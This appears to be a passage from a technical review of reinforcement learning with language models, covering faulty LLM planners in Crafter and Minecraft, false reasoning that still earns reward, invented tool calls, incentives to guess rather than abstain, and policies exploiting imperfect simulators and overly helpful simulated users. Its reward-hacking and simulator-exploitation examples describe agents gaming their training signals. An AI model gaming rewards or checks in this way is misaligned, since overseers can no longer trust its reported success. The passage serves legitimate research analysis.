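Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) introduced ELLM in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. ELLM gives an agent bonuses during training for doing what a planner suggests. They tested it in Crafter, the survival game from the previous section, after expanding the game to 260 possible actions, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a skeleton. A language model, Codex, suggests goals from a description of what the agent sees and carries. The program compares each goal with a caption of what the agent has just done, and gives a bonus if the two are similar enough. Each goal can earn a bonus only once per episode.

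Du and colleagues sorted the goals that Codex suggested and the goals that the agent was paid for. They did this for their main prompt and for another prompt with fewer examples and longer instructions:

| Kind of goal | Main prompt: suggested | Main prompt: rewarded | Other prompt: suggested | Other prompt: rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
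| Unsuited to the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Contrary to common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

In the phase without game reward, the agent using the main prompt unlocked about six different achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and one with a perfect list of goals unlocked about nine. With the other prompt, nearly a quarter of the suggestions were impossible, yet performance in this phase did not suffer. This is the clearest evidence that impossible goals do little harm when suggestions are used as a reward bonus. The agent gets a reward for any suggestion it achieves, so an impossible one doesn't prevent it from being rewarded for the others.

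The agent received bonuses for pointless goals. For example, "mine grass" makes no sense, but the agent can perform the action in front of some grass and collect the reward. With the main prompt, such goals made up a third of what the agent was rewarded for. A feasibility check wouldn't remove them, because the agent can carry them out.

These runs had a reliable detector because the captions came from the simulator's own labels. Du and colleagues also tried captions from a trained model, which sometimes led to rewards for the wrong achievement, especially when two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". Performance fell but remained fairly good over three seeds, a milder effect than the red-ball example would suggest. One likely reason is that the program captioned only successful actions, so even a mistaken bonus followed a success. The more harmful image-based rewards in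 the previous section lacked this protection.

Omitting a necessary step can be worse than suggesting an impossible one. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so the bonuses didn't help with that step. Du and colleagues warn that such gaps can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill, and suggest adding a general bonus for novelty.

Housekeep is a simulated household where a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong. Here too, the robot was much more successful during pretraining in the tasks where the language model recognised more of the correct placements. The model recognised 86% and 88% of them in the two tasks where the robot did better, and only 50% and 67% in the other two. With only four tasks, other differences between them could explain part of this gap.

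### A guessed crafting graph

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) presents DECKARD, a system that gives a language model much more influence over what the agent does but uses the agent's experience to correct the model's predictions. The agent plays Minecraft, where making a stone pickaxe requires a chain of earlier items: logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and cobblestone. Before the agent trains, Codex predicts the recipe for each of 391 items. DECKARD combines these predictions into a graph that links each item to the items it helps make.

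Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, the program looks for items that the agent hasn't obtained but has the predicted ingredients for, and picks one on the predicted route to the target. In the second, the agent carries out the steps it has already confirmed and explores until it obtains the new item or runs out of time. If it succeeds, the program marks the item as verified and corrects the graph. If the agent has tried every candidate a set number of times without success, the program stops favouring the predicted route and lets the agent explore from any verified item.

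So the agent relies on steps it has already confirmed, and only the last step is a guess. That matters because the guesses were often wrong. Codex got 55% of the recipes exactly right, or 69% for the 37 items in the tool tree. It also predicted that the agent could pick up glass, which the agent has to make. The agent eventually made glass, and the program corrected the recipe.

Even so, the language model's guesses greatly reduced exploration. DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million without the language model. Without the guesses, the agent trained skills for collecting an average of fifteen different items, most of which it didn't need. Both versions ended with the same success rate, so the language model only sped up learning.

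Nottingham and colleagues then deliberately added errors to a correct graph, either by deleting requirements or by adding sand as an unnecessary ingredient. Even at high error rates, the agent learned to make the pickaxe sooner than it did without a language model. This is good evidence that learners can recover from a faulty plan when they can test and revise it. But sand exists and the agent can collect it, so the added errors only caused detours. The program also supplied the list of real items, so the graph could never contain the equivalent of a red key.

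Minecraft planners without such a list do invent items. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposes tasks and writes programs to carry them out. One program tried to craft an acacia axe, and the game returned an error because no such item exists. GPT-4 then rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. *VoyagerVision* (2025) gives a copper sword as another impossible goal that Voyager's critic, a second GPT-4 agent, is supposed to catch. If Voyager gets stuck on a task for four rounds, it moves on to another. These examples show hallucinated steps but not a failure of reinforcement learning, because Voyager doesn't train any model weights and keeps its corrections in later prompts and a library of saved programs.

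### Do learners recover from bad advice?

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) tests bad advice directly, using three hand-written advisers for each MiniGrid task. They were designed to imitate the range of quality the researchers had seen from language models. The worst adviser responds only to the cell in front of the agent and doesn't check what the agent is carrying, so it may advise opening the door before the agent has the key. The agents used the advice as a starting point and then trained normally.

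In two simple tasks, walking across an empty room and opening a locked door, the order of the steps mattered little, and agents reached similar returns within a million steps whichever adviser they had. The adviser made a lasting difference in UnlockPickup, where the agent also has to pick up an object behind the door and the order of the steps matters most. With the worst adviser, the agent earned almost nothing for the first half-million steps and levelled off at a return near 0.1. With the better ones, it began at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

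It isn't clear that the bad advice caused the low plateau, since the worst adviser may only have failed to help. UnlockPickup is hard without help, and agents in Wang, Tang and colleagues' experiments solved it only 0.1% of the time without shaping.

Language models in training seem to cope fairly well with bad hints when a checker rewards the final answer. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives a policy parts of a solution as hints during training on maths problems. When the researchers put errors into the hints, a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost at most 3.9 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 2.7 on MATH500. A misleading hint usually leads to a wrong answer, which gets no reward, so training favours attempts that don't rely on it. The hints also cover only part of the solution, which limits the damage a bad one can do.

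Subgoals don't have to be very good to help. *SCOPE* (2025) trained an agent in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, using a language model's subgoals, which were often hard to interpret. Replacing them with clear, hand-made subgoals raised the success rate by only 2%. But unclear subgoals are a much easier test for the agent than impossible ones.

The evidence on planners is thinner than the evidence on judges. Lyu and colleagues could predict which flaw a policy would exploit because they had measured each judge's false-positive rate before training. A similar study of planners would measure how often they propose each kind of impossible step, then compare training runs using planners with different rates. Du and colleagues come closest, with two prompts in one game. Shahnazari and colleagues argue that papers claiming better results from planning should report whether the plans were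 feasible, and say that the evidence still doesn't consistently support such claims.

None of these studies compares learners that receive the same faulty plans as advice, as bonuses or as compulsory sequences. The argument that a plan's authority over the learner matters therefore rests on comparisons between quite different systems and on a simple, plausible mechanism, which is that a learner able to depart from the plan has a chance to discover that it is wrong.

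### Checking and repairing plans

The simplest check is to limit what the planner can suggest. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts the language model's goals to a task-specific set of valid, executable instructions. This would exclude the red key, but someone has to write the set first. It might still allow a valid goal at the wrong time. A check can also reject good steps. If it wrongly rejects the yellow key, the result is the same as when Codex never suggested the wood pickaxe.

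Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) built a more thorough check for Crafter in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, a large language model reads the game's published description and part of its source code, and produces a graph of which subgoals depend on which. During training, one language model proposes several plans of three subgoals each, another criticises and ranks them, and a third revises them if the critique calls for it. The agent receives the chosen plan and gets a bonus the first time it completes each subgoal in it.

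Short plans help by themselves. At 95% feasibility per step, all three subgoals are feasible 86% of the time. To see which parts of the system matter, Fan and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained for a million steps. The score combines the agent's success rates on Crafter's 22 achievements, and each figure has a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.8:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6% |
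| No bonus for completing subgoals | 16.1% |
| Bonus every time the agent repeats a subgoal | 15.5% |
| One language model writes the plan, with no critic or revision | 15.4% |
| Revision without a critic | 13.9% |
| No information about the game | 13.1% |
| Ordinary PPO with a larger network, no planner | 14.9% |

Without information about the game, the planner gave no clear benefit over having no planner. That comparison is rough, because the networks may differ and Fan and colleagues took some of the baseline figures from earlier papers. Revising plans without a critic did worse than not revising them, though only by about one standard deviation. Fan and colleagues found that language models tend to revise plans that were already satisfactory, so revision can introduce faults as well as remove them.

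The study doesn't report how many subgoals were infeasible in any version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing impossible steps rather than choosing more useful ones. The full system also needs up to three language-model calls per plan and detailed documentation, such as a game's source code, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have.

The system also gives the planner a success rate for each subgoal, which is the number of times the agent has achieved it divided by the number of times a plan included it. The rate for an impossible subgoal, such as getting a red key, would stay at zero however often the planner proposed it. The rate for a difficult but necessary subgoal can also stay at zero for a long time, and a planner that favors high success rates may then avoid it.

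Replanning after repeated failures has the same problem. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a difficult step on each attempt. If it gives up after 4 attempts, it abandons the step 66% of the time. A limit of 20 attempts reduces this to 12%, but then every impossible step wastes 20 attempts. Someone has to set this limit in DECKARD, and the best value depends on how many of the planner's suggestions are impossible, which no one knows beforehand.

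### Fading the planner out

The planner can also lose its influence as the learner improves. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the language model's guidance to the advantage as an extra term, which should become negligible once the policy performs better than the guidance. A mistake in the guidance then affects early exploration but has little effect on the final policy. The method also reduces the number of calls to the language model.

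The maths policy similarly did better when its hints were withdrawn gradually during training. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* reports a benchmark average of 62.6 with gradual withdrawal, compared with 60.8 when the hints stayed the same throughout. The paper takes this as evidence that training doesn't make the policy dependent on hints. It seems to me that the result more naturally suggests the opposite, since the policy that kept its hints throughout training did worse once they were gone, as we would expect if it had come to rely on them a little.

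Fading out the planner is only safe if the learner has started to succeed. If the planner's weight halves every 100,000 steps, it falls to about a thousandth of its original value after a million. An agent that still hasn't reached the goal by then is back to the sparse reward that the planner was added to address. Lowering the planner's weight only as the agent's success rate rises avoids this, but an agent stuck on an impossible compulsory step never succeeds, so the planner blocking it would keep its full influence.

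## Policies that invent facts and actions in their own reasoning

A policy that gets its plans from a separate language model can learn to ignore bad plans. In many newer agents, a single language model instead reads the situation, writes its reasoning and then gives its action, and reinforcement learning trains the reasoning and the action together. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "reasoning hallucination" for text that looks logical but contains invented or unjustified steps.

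### A false thought before a successful move

Suppose that in state $s$ the policy writes a thought $z$ and then an action $a$. The probability of the two together is

$$\pi(z,a\mid s)=\pi(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,z)$$

The environment carries out only the action, so the reward $r(s,a)$ doesn't depend on the thought. For a single turn, the average advantage of a thought is therefore

$$A(z)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,z)\,r(s,a)-\bar r(s)$$

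where $\bar r(s)$ is the policy's average reward in that state. A false thought becomes more common if the actions that follow it do better than average. If the policy would act the same way whatever it had written, $A(z)$ is zero for every thought, and the reward can't separate true thoughts from false ones.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player starts directly below the box. The policy writes that it has reached the target and must push the target to the right. Both claims are wrong. It then tries to move right twice, into a wall, and moves up once, which happens to push the box next to the target. In the second turn, it writes that the box is on its left, although the box is directly above, and its moves take the player around to the far end of the box's row. Only its third thought, to push the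 box to the right, is correct.

That push earns 1.0, and the first two turns each incur a penalty of 0.3, so the run totals 0.4. If 0.4 is above the group's average, GRPO makes the two false descriptions more likely along with the useful moves.

Rewarding the outcome discourages false reasoning more in some tasks than in others. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studies agents that gather information over several turns to work out a hidden answer. It separates choosing actions from updating beliefs, and assumes that a better final belief never lowers the expected reward. This is reasonable when the agent is rewarded for naming the hidden answer, because a false belief will usually lead to a wrong answer. In Sokoban, however, a false description in the agent's reasoning may not lower the reward.

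### Reasoning that shrinks or ignores the situation

For RAGEN, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The games were Sokoban, Frozen Lake (crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole) and Bandit (choosing between two options whose names hint at their payoffs). Each update used 16 runs from each of 8 starting points, with at most five turns per run. The reward covered the whole run, with a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the required format of reasoning followed by an answer. It therefore encouraged the policy to include a reasoning section but did not directly reward accurate reasoning.

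In Sokoban, the reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 training steps, and to 90 after 200. In Bandit, it fell from 66 tokens to 18. Before training, the Bandit policy's reasoning covered what names such as Dragon and Phoenix might suggest about the payoffs. By step 150, it mostly repeated a plan to choose Dragon, without giving a reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap.

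Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse. Bandit agents trained with reasoning outscored those trained without it, 100% to 81% on new names and 68% to 56% when the names were misleading. In Sokoban, agents trained with and without reasoning succeeded about equally often (21.5% and 20.7%), and those without it did better on a version with unfamiliar symbols. It's not surprising that training removes reasoning when it helps so little. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards don't distinguish coherent reasoning from trial and error. Their printed runs show that false descriptions can earn reward, but not how often this happens.

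The follow-up examined a less visible failure. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, asked whether the reasoning depends on the situation at all. With $X$ for the input and $Z$ for the reasoning, a standard identity splits the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy, $H(Z\mid X)$, measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies for the same input $X$. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Developers often monitor only entropy. But a policy could write "I should move towards the target" in a hundred different ways, whatever the grid looks like, and have high entropy with almost no mutual information. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse.

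They estimate the mutual information by checking how probable the policy finds each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch. Reasoning that is specific to its prompt should usually be most probable after that prompt. With 64 prompts, generic reasoning would be most probable after its own prompt only 1.6% of the time. In training, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure correlated with success at 0.39, and the entropy measures at −0.11 to −0.14.

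A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and the measure detects whether the reasoning depends on the input, not whether it is true. For example, a policy that always wrote "left" for "right" would produce reasoning that depends closely on the grid but is all wrong.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all the runs earn similar rewards. The advantages are then close to zero, so the update is dominated by terms that keep the policy near its starting point or its output varied, regardless of the task. They therefore leave such prompts out of each update. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised peak success in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The gains were less consistent with GRPO, where Sokoban improved by 9 points and Frozen Lake fell by 3. The filter keeps the reasoning more responsive to the situation, but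 the reward still depends only on the outcome.

### Calls to tools that don't exist

An agent calls software tools by name, so it can call one that doesn't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test from 296 tools in which the user asks for something that requires a particular tool. In one version, the model has no tools. In the other, it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should reply that it can't help, and a language-model judge flags any answer that invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

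They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, once with written reasoning before each call and once without:

| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general. The table fits this, but the model trained with reasoning also learned far more of the task. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model, so comparing the two at equal reward would have been a fairer test. The 100% figure also needs caution, because the system prompt in that version told the model to think and then call a function. The 90.2% figure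 doesn't have this problem, since the prompt there only described a helpful assistant.

Training on grade-school maths problems, which involve no tools, also raised both hallucination rates. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just learning a habit of calling tools. Yin and colleagues suggest that rewarding confident chains of reasoning teaches a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. They also found that the maths training changed the model's internal representations of tool questions much more than those of maths questions, but acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause.

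Results for the newer Qwen3 models, which have a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off, are much less dramatic. With no tool available, turning reasoning on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four questions. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, both increases were about 4 points. Reasoning raised the rate in all four comparisons, but a model can evidently reason and still rarely invent a tool when it has none.

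Repairing the trained Qwen2.5 model was difficult. When no tool was available, it invented one 90.2% of the time, and telling it to use only the tools provided lowered that rate to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pairs of good and bad responses, with unnecessary refusals among the bad ones. The rate fell to 55.8%, still well above its level before the original training, and the reward on tool-use tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34, losing nearly half of the gain from that training.

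### Answers to questions that have none

Policies also invent missing premises. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives the example of a problem in which someone erases one of several consecutive positive integers from a blackboard, and the rest have an average of 35 7/17. The original problem says the numbers start at 1. Without that premise, the problem has no single answer, but a policy trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

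Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 maths problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models on all three unanswerable test sets. The starting rates were fairly low, so the models didn't reliably give that reply even before training.

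These models date from 2024, and evidence from 2026 is limited. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more and that reinforcement learning makes them less likely to abstain, but it relies largely on studies from 2025. *R^3* (2026), which trained a model to reason about a robot's next instruction, provides a small counterexample. A sample of 30 of the base model's reasoning traces contained three invented objects. An intermediate training stage removed them, and reinforcement learning didn't bring them back. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that the increase isn't inevitable.

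### What a wrong guess costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the loss of refusals to scoring that rewards guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never does worse. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. They focus mainly on tests, but a checker in reinforcement learning usually scores answers the same way, so training directly reinforces guessing.

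Suppose a GRPO group contains one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three refusals. The table shows the advantages with the usual reward and with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer:

| Answer | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess (one) | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Wrong guess (four) | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" (three) | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Average over all five guesses | +0.23 | −0.32 |

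Without the penalty, training favours guessing even though four guesses out of five are wrong. With a penalty of $c$, a guess earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The policy should therefore guess only when it is more than 50% confident for $c=1$, 75% for $c=3$ and 90% for $c=9$. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

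Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the penalty in training, where it could backfire. If a policy solves only 20% of problems at first, each attempt loses 0.6 on average when $c=1$. The policy could learn to refuse every problem before it learns to solve more of them. Every answer in a group would then earn zero, so the advantages would be zero and learning would stop. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves might avoid this.

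Shi and colleagues tried a different reward. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, and the policy earned a reward of 1 only for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem or for answering an answerable one correctly.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
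| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Each arrow compares ordinary training with training on the mixture. The smallest model hardly ever refused unanswerable maths problems after training on the 10% mixture, and it needed 30% unanswerable problems before it refused most unanswerable questions. Accuracy on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, fell even for this model, so excessive refusals probably don't explain the whole loss. Larger proportions of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. A manual check of 300 modified problems found that about 13% weren't properly unanswerable, so some of the training labels were also wrong.

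This reward doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ the probability that the policy's answer is correct. The expected reward is $u$ for refusing and $p$ for answering, so refusing is better only if $u>p$. On a hard problem that clearly has an answer, $u$ is near zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than refusing. The policy learns to notice missing information, which is useful, but it isn't rewarded for admitting that a problem is too difficult.

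Shi and colleagues interpret their results more broadly, partly because refusals on unanswerable factual questions rose to as much as 99% after training on only mathematical problems. But their answerable test questions were all mathematical, so the tests could not rule out that the policy had learned to refuse nearly every factual question, which would also produce the 99%.

### Rewards for describing the state correctly

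An agent in the middle of a task can't stop and refuse, so some researchers reward it for describing its situation accurately. *VAGEN* (2025) does this for agents that work from images, using a language-model judge to score their reasoning about the world. The extra reward is therefore subject to the judge's weaknesses. The paper includes a case study of reward hacking and over-optimisation, and uses structured evaluation and a repetition penalty to counter them.

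A program can do the checking if the environment is simple enough. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses games with hidden information, such as finding a coloured object under one of several cups. The agent writes down what it believes, and a program can compare this with the answers that the evidence so far allows. This can expose beliefs that contradict the evidence and actions that contradict the agent's beliefs. Allowing longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem, since raising the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by at most 0.4 percentage points on each of three test sets. The check is exact, but it requires a program that can track what the agent has seen and work out what follows from it, which would be hard to build for a web browser or a kitchen.

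Even with a correct description of the current state, a policy may choose the wrong action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers placed an accurate table of the state directly before a model had to give a command. Qwen3-8B broke a safety rule in 32% of attempts with the table, compared with 49% without it, and Qwen3.5-9B in 16%, compared with 40%. Both models did better with their own reasoning than with the table. Fluent reasoning written for a different history gave no benefit, so the content mattered. Rewarding correct descriptions of the state would therefore cover only part of what useful reasoning does, because the policy also has to work out what the state implies for its next action.

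## Simulated experience, memory and self-grading

A false sentence in a policy's reasoning usually harms only the episode in which it occurs. Mistakes last longer when a component's output becomes data for later training, as can happen with simulators, stored notes and policies that grade their own answers.

### How errors build up in a simulator

If each transition that a simulator predicts is correct 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a thirty-step episode contains no error is

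$$0.97^{30}\approx 0.40$$

At 99% accuracy per step the figure is 74%, and at 99.9% it is 97%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured what such errors do in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from four text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Seven language-model agents then attempted tasks in the real environment and in the simulator. Finally, the researchers replayed the actions from the simulated runs in the real environment. The success rates are averages over the seven agents:

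| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The simple formula overestimates failure here. At 79% accuracy, it predicts that fewer than 10% of ten-step shopping episodes would be free of errors, yet most simulated successes seem to have remained successes in the replay. Many of the mismatches must be harmless, such as different wording for the same state.

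The averages obscure some large gaps between simulated and real results. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated episode, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game. If it had been training on the simulator's rewards, 31% of its rewarded episodes would have been accepted errors from the start. WebShop had the opposite problem. GPT-5 completed 51% of the real tasks but only 33% of the simulated ones, so the simulator often marked an agent as failing when it could have completed the real task.

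How much an error matters depends on what the agent needs to know. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a simulated shop page that reproduces nearly everything except the product the agent is looking for. The page would score highly on textual similarity, so the paper proposes checking instead whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks each predicted transition against a program that runs the actual environment. It gives the simulator the correct current state every time, which separates new mistakes from those carried over from earlier steps.

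### How a policy exploits a simulator

The agents in the table didn't train in the simulator, so they couldn't adapt to its mistakes, but a policy trained there can. For example, the DoorKey simulator wrongly opens the locked door for an agent without the key. An agent that fetches the key first reaches the goal at step 40, while one that skips it gets there at step 25. With a discount of 0.99, the first route is worth 0.67 and the second 0.78, so training favours the false route even if the policy has already learned the real one. An accepted error in a maths problem usually gets the same reward as a correct answer, but here the error gets a higher reward.

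The agent can exploit this mistake even if the simulator makes it only occasionally. If the door wrongly opens on 3% of attempts, an agent that tries up to 30 times gets through in 60% of episodes, though it would never get through in the real grid. Testing the simulator on old episodes probably wouldn't reveal much of a problem, because few of them contain an agent repeatedly trying a locked door, as the trained policy would often do.

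*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines an exploitable simulator, following Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the simulator ranks all of them correctly or scores them all equally. With a finite set of policies, a designer can always find an imperfect reward that is safe in this sense, but the same conditions don't guarantee a safe imperfect simulator. These results apply to simulators of any kind and, like the earlier theorem on rewards, don't predict whether training will find the bad policy.

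The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the definition rules out exploitation. This fits the older practice of keeping simulated rollouts short. MBPO, a method described in the survey *World Models* (2026), starts each rollout from a real recorded state, runs it for 1 to 25 steps, and mixes the results with real data. At 97% accuracy per step, a five-step rollout is free of errors 86% of the time. But short rollouts give little protection against a mistake like the open door, which needs only one step.

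Another approach is to trust doubtful predictions less. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a learned world model, estimates a hallucination score $H$ for each short sequence of actions and reduces the reward $R$ accordingly:

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a score of 0.4, a predicted success keeps 60% of its reward. The correction depends on a second learned model, so a hallucination that this model misses still receives the full reward.

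### Training without the real environment

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which trains language-model agents entirely on simulated episodes. The simulator, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, receives the task, the episode so far and similar episodes retrieved from a store. It writes out its reasoning before predicting the next state and reward. At the end, it gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that the agent has completed the task.

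The simulator had learned from recorded real episodes, but the agents had no contact with the real environment until the final test. Chen and colleagues compared them with agents that trained on about 80,000 real steps, and with a third group that trained in simulation first and then on 5,000 real steps. These are the average success rates in the real environment for three agent models trained with GRPO:

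| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulation only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulation, then a little real training | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

This is good evidence that an imperfect simulator can teach useful behaviour and prepare agents well for a short period of real training. The WebArena result, on realistic websites, is weaker evidence. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% for agents trained only in simulation, but its table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. Training in the real WebArena is also a weak baseline, because the sites are slow and hard to reset.

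The main results also don't compare the agents' success in simulation with their success in reality. An agent that reaches 64% in the real shop might have reached 65% or 95% in the simulated one, and only a large gap would suggest that it exploited the simulator. DreamGym's choice of tasks could also hide some errors. It creates variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since these are supposed to be feasible but challenging. But an impossible task would also produce mixed results if the simulator occasionally marked it as complete.

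A simulator can sometimes help by being unrealistic. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on simulated office tasks scored 64.7 on tasks involving two apps and 34.5 on tasks involving three. When trained in the real environment instead, it scored 60.8 and 28.6. The paper's explanation is that the real software gave short, fixed error messages, while the simulator explained what was wrong, for example that a meeting overlapped with lunch.

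### Simulated users who help too much

That kind of helpfulness becomes a problem when the language model plays a customer. *ARGUS* (2026) checked dialogues in which an agent had completed its task to see whether the simulated user had followed its own instructions. With existing simulators, the user had broken them in 48.1% to 60.6% of these dialogues. Some users revealed important information too early, and others accepted any compromise when the agent struggled. The paper's own simulator lowered the figure to 33.6%. Some of the agents might have succeeded without the extra help. The study didn't train agents, so it only suggests what they might learn to exploit.

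*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to handle requests from a simulated customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, and rewarded them for bringing a real database to the correct final state. The simulated customer therefore couldn't grant a false success directly, but it could make success easier. The researchers varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent's training reward rose faster and reached a higher level than at 1.0. However, its performance on τ²-Bench, a separate set of customer-service tasks, then deteriorated, while the agent trained with the more varied customer maintained its performance.

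This is measured exploitation in the sense that reward rose while performance elsewhere fell. The paper suggests that agents learn which phrasings draw extra hints from a predictable customer. They might instead just become used to one way of speaking, and the two reward curves aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the fix is to raise the temperature, which takes one change to a setting.

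### When the policy's own majority is the reward

Some training methods use no separate judge. The policy answers a question many times, a program finds the most common final answer, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. How well this works depends on how often the most common answer is right.

Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. The correct answer will usually win the vote, and training can raise its share towards 100%. But if the policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, training removes the correct one. In a GRPO group of eight with five identical wrong answers and three correct ones, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a given prompt,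 this reward drives the policy towards whichever answer was already most likely.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers per problem. Average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems rose at first, roughly doubling at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the training sets, the peak was about as high as with a checker that knew the correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, the method achieved about 75% of the checker's final result.

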